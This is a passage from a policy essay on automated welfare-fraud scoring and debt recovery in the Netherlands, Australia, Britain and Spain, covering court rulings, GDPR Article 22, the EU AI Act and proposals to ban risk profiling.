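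Finally, she should set a stopping rule before the results come in. Groot Wassink did stop Smart Check, to his credit, but he required certainty that the model did not discriminate, which no statistical test can provide. A usable rule would set numerical limits. For example, the city could stop if the share of investigations that found errors did not rise by at least a quarter, or if any listed group was wrongly flagged at more than 1.2 times the rate of another. It could apply the second limit to its caseworkers as well. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

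## Legal limits and the power to contest a decision

An alderman chose to end Amsterdam's Smart Check, but claimants elsewhere have had to rely on the law, with mixed results. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, while Robodebt ran for more than four years even though it was unlawful from the start. How well a safeguard works depends largely on whether it takes effect before payments stop and whether it protects people who never complain.

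### Proving the debt

Australian law already required officials to establish what a person had earned in each fortnight, which should have stopped Robodebt. But tribunals corrected only the cases that reached them. The law therefore needs to require officials both to prove a debt and to apply a tribunal's reasoning to every similar case.

Neither duty would have helped Dutch parents much, because the tax authority could usually prove that a parent had left €100 unpaid. Only a proportionality rule, or the hardship clause that the cabinet refused in 2004, would have stopped it from reclaiming €9,600.

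The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in early December 2025, gave Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) more power to find and collect debts. Under a part of the Act that took effect two months later, DWP can send a bank an "eligibility verification notice". The bank must look through the accounts DWP specifies and report information that helps DWP check people's entitlement, according to DWP's *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act*. Universal Credit normally ends when savings pass £16,000, so a bank might report a woman with £18,000. Her claim may be correct if she is looking after the money for her disabled brother, but the balance alone doesn't show that.

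DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* cites £9.5 billion of overpayments in 2024 to 2025 as the reason for the power to have banks search accounts. It also provides for an independent reviewer, which Robodebt never had. Critics object that the searches will include the accounts of people who are not under suspicion. Big Brother Watch's *What do the Government’s bank spying powers mean for me?* (2025) reports that more than 240,000 people signed its petition against the measure.

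The harm will depend on what DWP does with a match. Asking the woman about her savings would take only a phone call. Stopping her payments before asking would repeat HMRC's mistake with the flight records, and a review completed months later would come too late to help her pay her rent.

The same Act lets DWP take debts from some people's bank accounts without going to court. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this applies to debtors who are neither on benefits nor in jobs where the employer deducts their tax. They can still appeal against the debt, but they have to start the case themselves. HMRC has had a similar power over tax debtors since 2015, so the power alone does not show that the state takes less care over people who have claimed benefits. Comparing the amount DWP leaves debtors with the £5,000 minimum that HMRC must leave them would be more informative.

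### Australia since the Royal Commission

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework and a body to audit the systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the Commission's recommendations outright or in principle. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of legislation that let agencies automate decisions, only some of which include safeguards.

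A public consultation closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, and on 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would put both recommendations into law, with mandatory transparency, human oversight and rights of review. The government was unlikely to support it, and a spokesperson said the department was still consulting.

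Meanwhile, ministers have continued to automate decisions. Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher (2026) warned in June that a bill on disability support would allow automated decisions with very few safeguards. They wanted Parliament to specify which decisions are safe to automate. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) objects that reviewers of the new automated assessments can only order another assessment and let the system decide again. If the first assessment was accurate and the formula was at fault, the claimant would get the same result again.

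### Reasons and source code

People struggle to contest a decision when they don't know how the agency reached it. Spain's Supreme Court dealt with this problem in a case about BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. The government created the discount in 2009 for an estimated 5 million households. It later tightened the rules and made existing recipients register again by the end of 2018, according to FSFE (2026), which campaigns for free software. Faults in the program's configuration wrongly affected thousands of vulnerable people.

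Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing security and intellectual property, and Civio lost several times in lower courts. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). According to Civio (2025), the judges held that neither objection automatically overrides the public's right to information. They weighed the interests on both sides, so an agency with a stronger security argument might still win.

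Source code is particularly useful for a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed rules, because a reader can compare each line with the regulation. It would also have exposed the errors in Arkansas's care formula. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees are much less informative on their own, and Lighthouse Reports needed the training data to test them. Openness alone would not have stopped Robodebt. Newspapers had explained the averaging by early 2017, but the government kept using it for almost three more years.

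Court action is also slow. A family that wrongly lost its discount in 2018 would have benefited from an explanation at the time. In an outline for a talk, Juan Pedro Quintana, the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, treats giving reasons as a substantive requirement for automated decisions (Quintana (2026)). Many claimants would find reasons more useful than access to the source code. If Robodebt letters had included the sentence "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year," the woman who had worked for half the year would have seen the mistake at once.

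### Article 22 and the official who signs

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions for consent, contracts, and laws that contain suitable safeguards.

Most welfare scores fall outside the ban because an official makes the final decision. The Austrian judges narrowed this escape route when they held that a score can itself be the decision if staff rely on it heavily. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection regulator advised that an agency can use a risk score to choose files without a special law, provided it meets five conditions:

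1. It looks for discrimination beforehand and deals with what it finds.
2. It repeats the test periodically.
3. Any legal effects begin only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection has no other significant effect on the person.
5. The person can learn of the selection if a decision follows.

Dutch agencies meet some of these conditions. The interior ministry sent parliament a study of their practice along with its policy response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). Agencies told the researchers that staff always examine the file before any decision. They also said that their decisions do not mention that a risk score played a part, and that they had only begun to test for discrimination. The ministry warns against generalising from the study, which had a limited design and relied on the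 agencies' own accounts.

The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet. When the Dutch childcare model selected a new applicant for checking, she got no money until staff had finished. A one-day wait might not count as a significant effect, but a two-month wait surely would, even if an official eventually approved the claim. On that reading, the law would require agencies to keep paying existing claimants during a check and to check new ones quickly.

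Failing to tell people about a score also makes discrimination harder to challenge. In the Netherlands, people usually cannot complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about government decisions of this kind. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, describes an exception for race in social security, which allowed the institute to hear dozens of cases from parents about childcare benefits. A disabled man who suspects a score singled him out for his disability must instead go to an administrative court, which costs more. In March 2026 the government said it would start work on extending the law.

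Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 narrows the ban on fully automated decisions mainly to those that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases an agency may automate a decision if people can challenge it and ask for a human to review it.

### When staff overrule a score

These rules depend on officials noticing when the software is wrong. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, found that Polish job centre staff changed fewer than one in a hundred of the profiles the computer suggested. That would be reasonable only if the profiles were right more than 99% of the time, and no known method of predicting unemployment is nearly that accurate.

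Staff did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling the software required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of the county's decisions. The software alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, and the workers cut it to 9%.

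The difference probably comes from what the workers knew and what they could do. A call worker has just heard about the family from the person reporting it, so she can compare that account with the score. A Polish counsellor had the same short interview answers that the computer had scored. The counsellor also had a queue of people waiting and little to gain by disagreeing.

Officials can also bring their own prejudices to a decision. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received advice about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The third, with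 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern, but it took place soon after the childcare scandal, which may have made officials more careful. Nobody knows how long any such effect lasts.

Agencies could test their reviewers cheaply by counting how many flagged people they clear. Careful investigators should have cleared about two thirds of the people Rotterdam's model flagged. If an agency finds fault with 900 out of 1,000 people flagged by such a model, its reviewers are probably not reviewing the cases. DWP's blind referrals for benefit advances are a good way to keep caseworkers' judgement independent.

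### What the EU's AI Act will cover

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their training data and design for human oversight. Before a public body first uses such a system, it must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. It has to describe who will be affected, how they might be harmed, who will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong.

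These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the duty in the third section to assess the effect on rights. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

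The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it excludes several of the worst cases. The table shows how the Act would probably apply to earlier systems.

| System | Would it count as AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Officials wrote the averaging rule |
| HMRC's travel checks | No | Staff matched two lists |
| BOSCO | No | It applies eligibility rules |
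| SyRI | Doubtful | Officials chose the indicators, and the government disclosed little else |
| The Dutch childcare model | Yes | It learned from past applications |
| Rotterdam's model | Yes | It learned from past investigations |

A compulsory assessment might have made a difference in Rotterdam, where the city had written code to test for bias but never ran it. But an assessment on paper can miss bias. Amsterdam's Smart Check passed its reviews, and the bias that ended the project appeared only when the model scored real applications.

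Agencies also largely decide themselves whether their systems are high-risk. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, they had classified 38 of the 1,392 algorithms on the Dutch public register as high-risk by late March 2026. Many of the others do harmless jobs such as sorting e-mail, so the low share does not prove evasion. But the data protection regulator has warned that agencies misclassify algorithms to avoid the transparency rules, and many municipal bodies had registered nothing.

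### The ban on some social scoring

The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems that rate people over time, using their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

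The American use of credit scores to judge immigrants comes close to the first kind. A lender records a late payment on a sofa, and years later an immigration official counts it against a green card application. Fraud scores are harder to classify. Rotterdam mostly used welfare records to check welfare claims, so the city could argue that the data stayed in its original setting and that a check is a proportionate response. A prosecutor might answer that no behaviour justified visiting a woman's home because she was young, in debt and had a child.

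The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is the European rule that comes closest to addressing the charge that benefits algorithms treat productivity as a measure of worth. If an agency used AI to give less hardship money to people with poor job prospects, it would be treating them worse without any misconduct to justify it, and the ban would arguably apply. The ban covers only AI systems, so it would not apply to an official who did the same with a spreadsheet.

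### Whether to ban profiling

In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission called on the government to stop its current and planned uses of data-driven profiling. It repeated the demand in its final report in June, as one of ten recommendations (NL Times' *State commission* (2026)). The Commission recommends random checks instead. It argues that agencies have repeatedly broken the law with these tools, presented a political choice as a technical one, and seldom shown that profiling works better.

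If the government keeps profiling anyway, the Commission wants a central regulator to examine each profile before use, because separate agencies cannot see how their checks add up. A single mother might face extra scrutiny from the benefits office, the student grants agency and her city in the same year, while each considers its own check proportionate.

Amnesty International wants a legal ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that profiling singles people out because they resemble past offenders, not because of anything they have done. It also says that nobody can reliably measure a person's "risk" of fraud, and that technical fixes cannot remove bias that comes from society. Its definition of profiling leaves room for checks prompted by concrete evidence about one person, so an official could presumably still ask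 why one file lists a man as single and another as married.

The ministry replies that risk selection is essential for agencies with very large numbers of files, because it directs scarce staff to the files that need attention. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds that the law allows profiling within strict limits and bans direct distinctions by race altogether. A working group drafting Dutch technical standards split over profiles that indirectly disadvantage an ethnic group. The majority thought that a justification could exist in theory, while Amnesty and two other groups said that none exists in practice.

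The evidence does not fully support either side. Results from DWP's advances model suggest that a score can work, although the savings were small and DWP measured them itself. Amnesty's claim that profiling is inherently discriminatory is stronger than its evidence on effectiveness. When error rates differ between groups, an imperfect model will fail at least one test of fairness, but which failures count as discrimination is a legal question.

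The Commission also argues that profiling can increase the number of wrong claims, because people whom the agency no longer checks may take more risks. Agencies rarely consider this. If officials move 50 checks from one group to another with a higher error rate, wrong claims might fall from 100 to 95 in the second group but rise from 50 to 60 in the first. The checks would then find more errors, but the total number of errors would rise by five. Whether this happens with benefits is unknown, and it's unlikely where most errors are honest mistakes.

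Random checks also burden people whose claims are correct. If 4% of claims are wrong, an agency must check about 25 people at random to find one error. With a tool three times as good at finding errors, it would need to check about eight, sparing about 17 people. Treating everyone alike may justify the extra checks if people only have to send in a payslip, but home visits are much harder to defend. An agency could reserve those for cases where a lighter check has already found something.

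The legal researcher Carolus Grütters suggested to the Commission, as a compromise, that agencies be required to use random samples unless they could show that this was impossible and that their own selection did not discriminate. He would also define a "selection decision" in general administrative law and attach safeguards to it, which could give people a way to contest being chosen. "Impossible" is probably too strict a test, since random checks are nearly always possible, though sometimes very wasteful. If the test were gross inefficiency instead, his proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency, which has the data.

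A ban's effect depends partly on which uses it covers. The ban Amnesty calls for would cover predictions that someone will break a rule, so France could keep searching its records for people missing out on benefits. The Commission defines profiling more broadly and is wary even of helpful uses, because an agency that collects data to support people can later use it to punish them.

Dutch agencies can continue profiling for now. On 16 June 2026 parliament rejected a motion to carry out the Commission's advice on profiling, and another to make discrimination tests compulsory across the public sector (Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026)). In July the interior minister wrote that responding to all the Commission's recommendations would take some time.

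Banning only the scores would also leave officials free to follow their own suspicions, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. Random selection would remove both kinds of bias from the choice of whom to check, but not from the investigator's later decisions.
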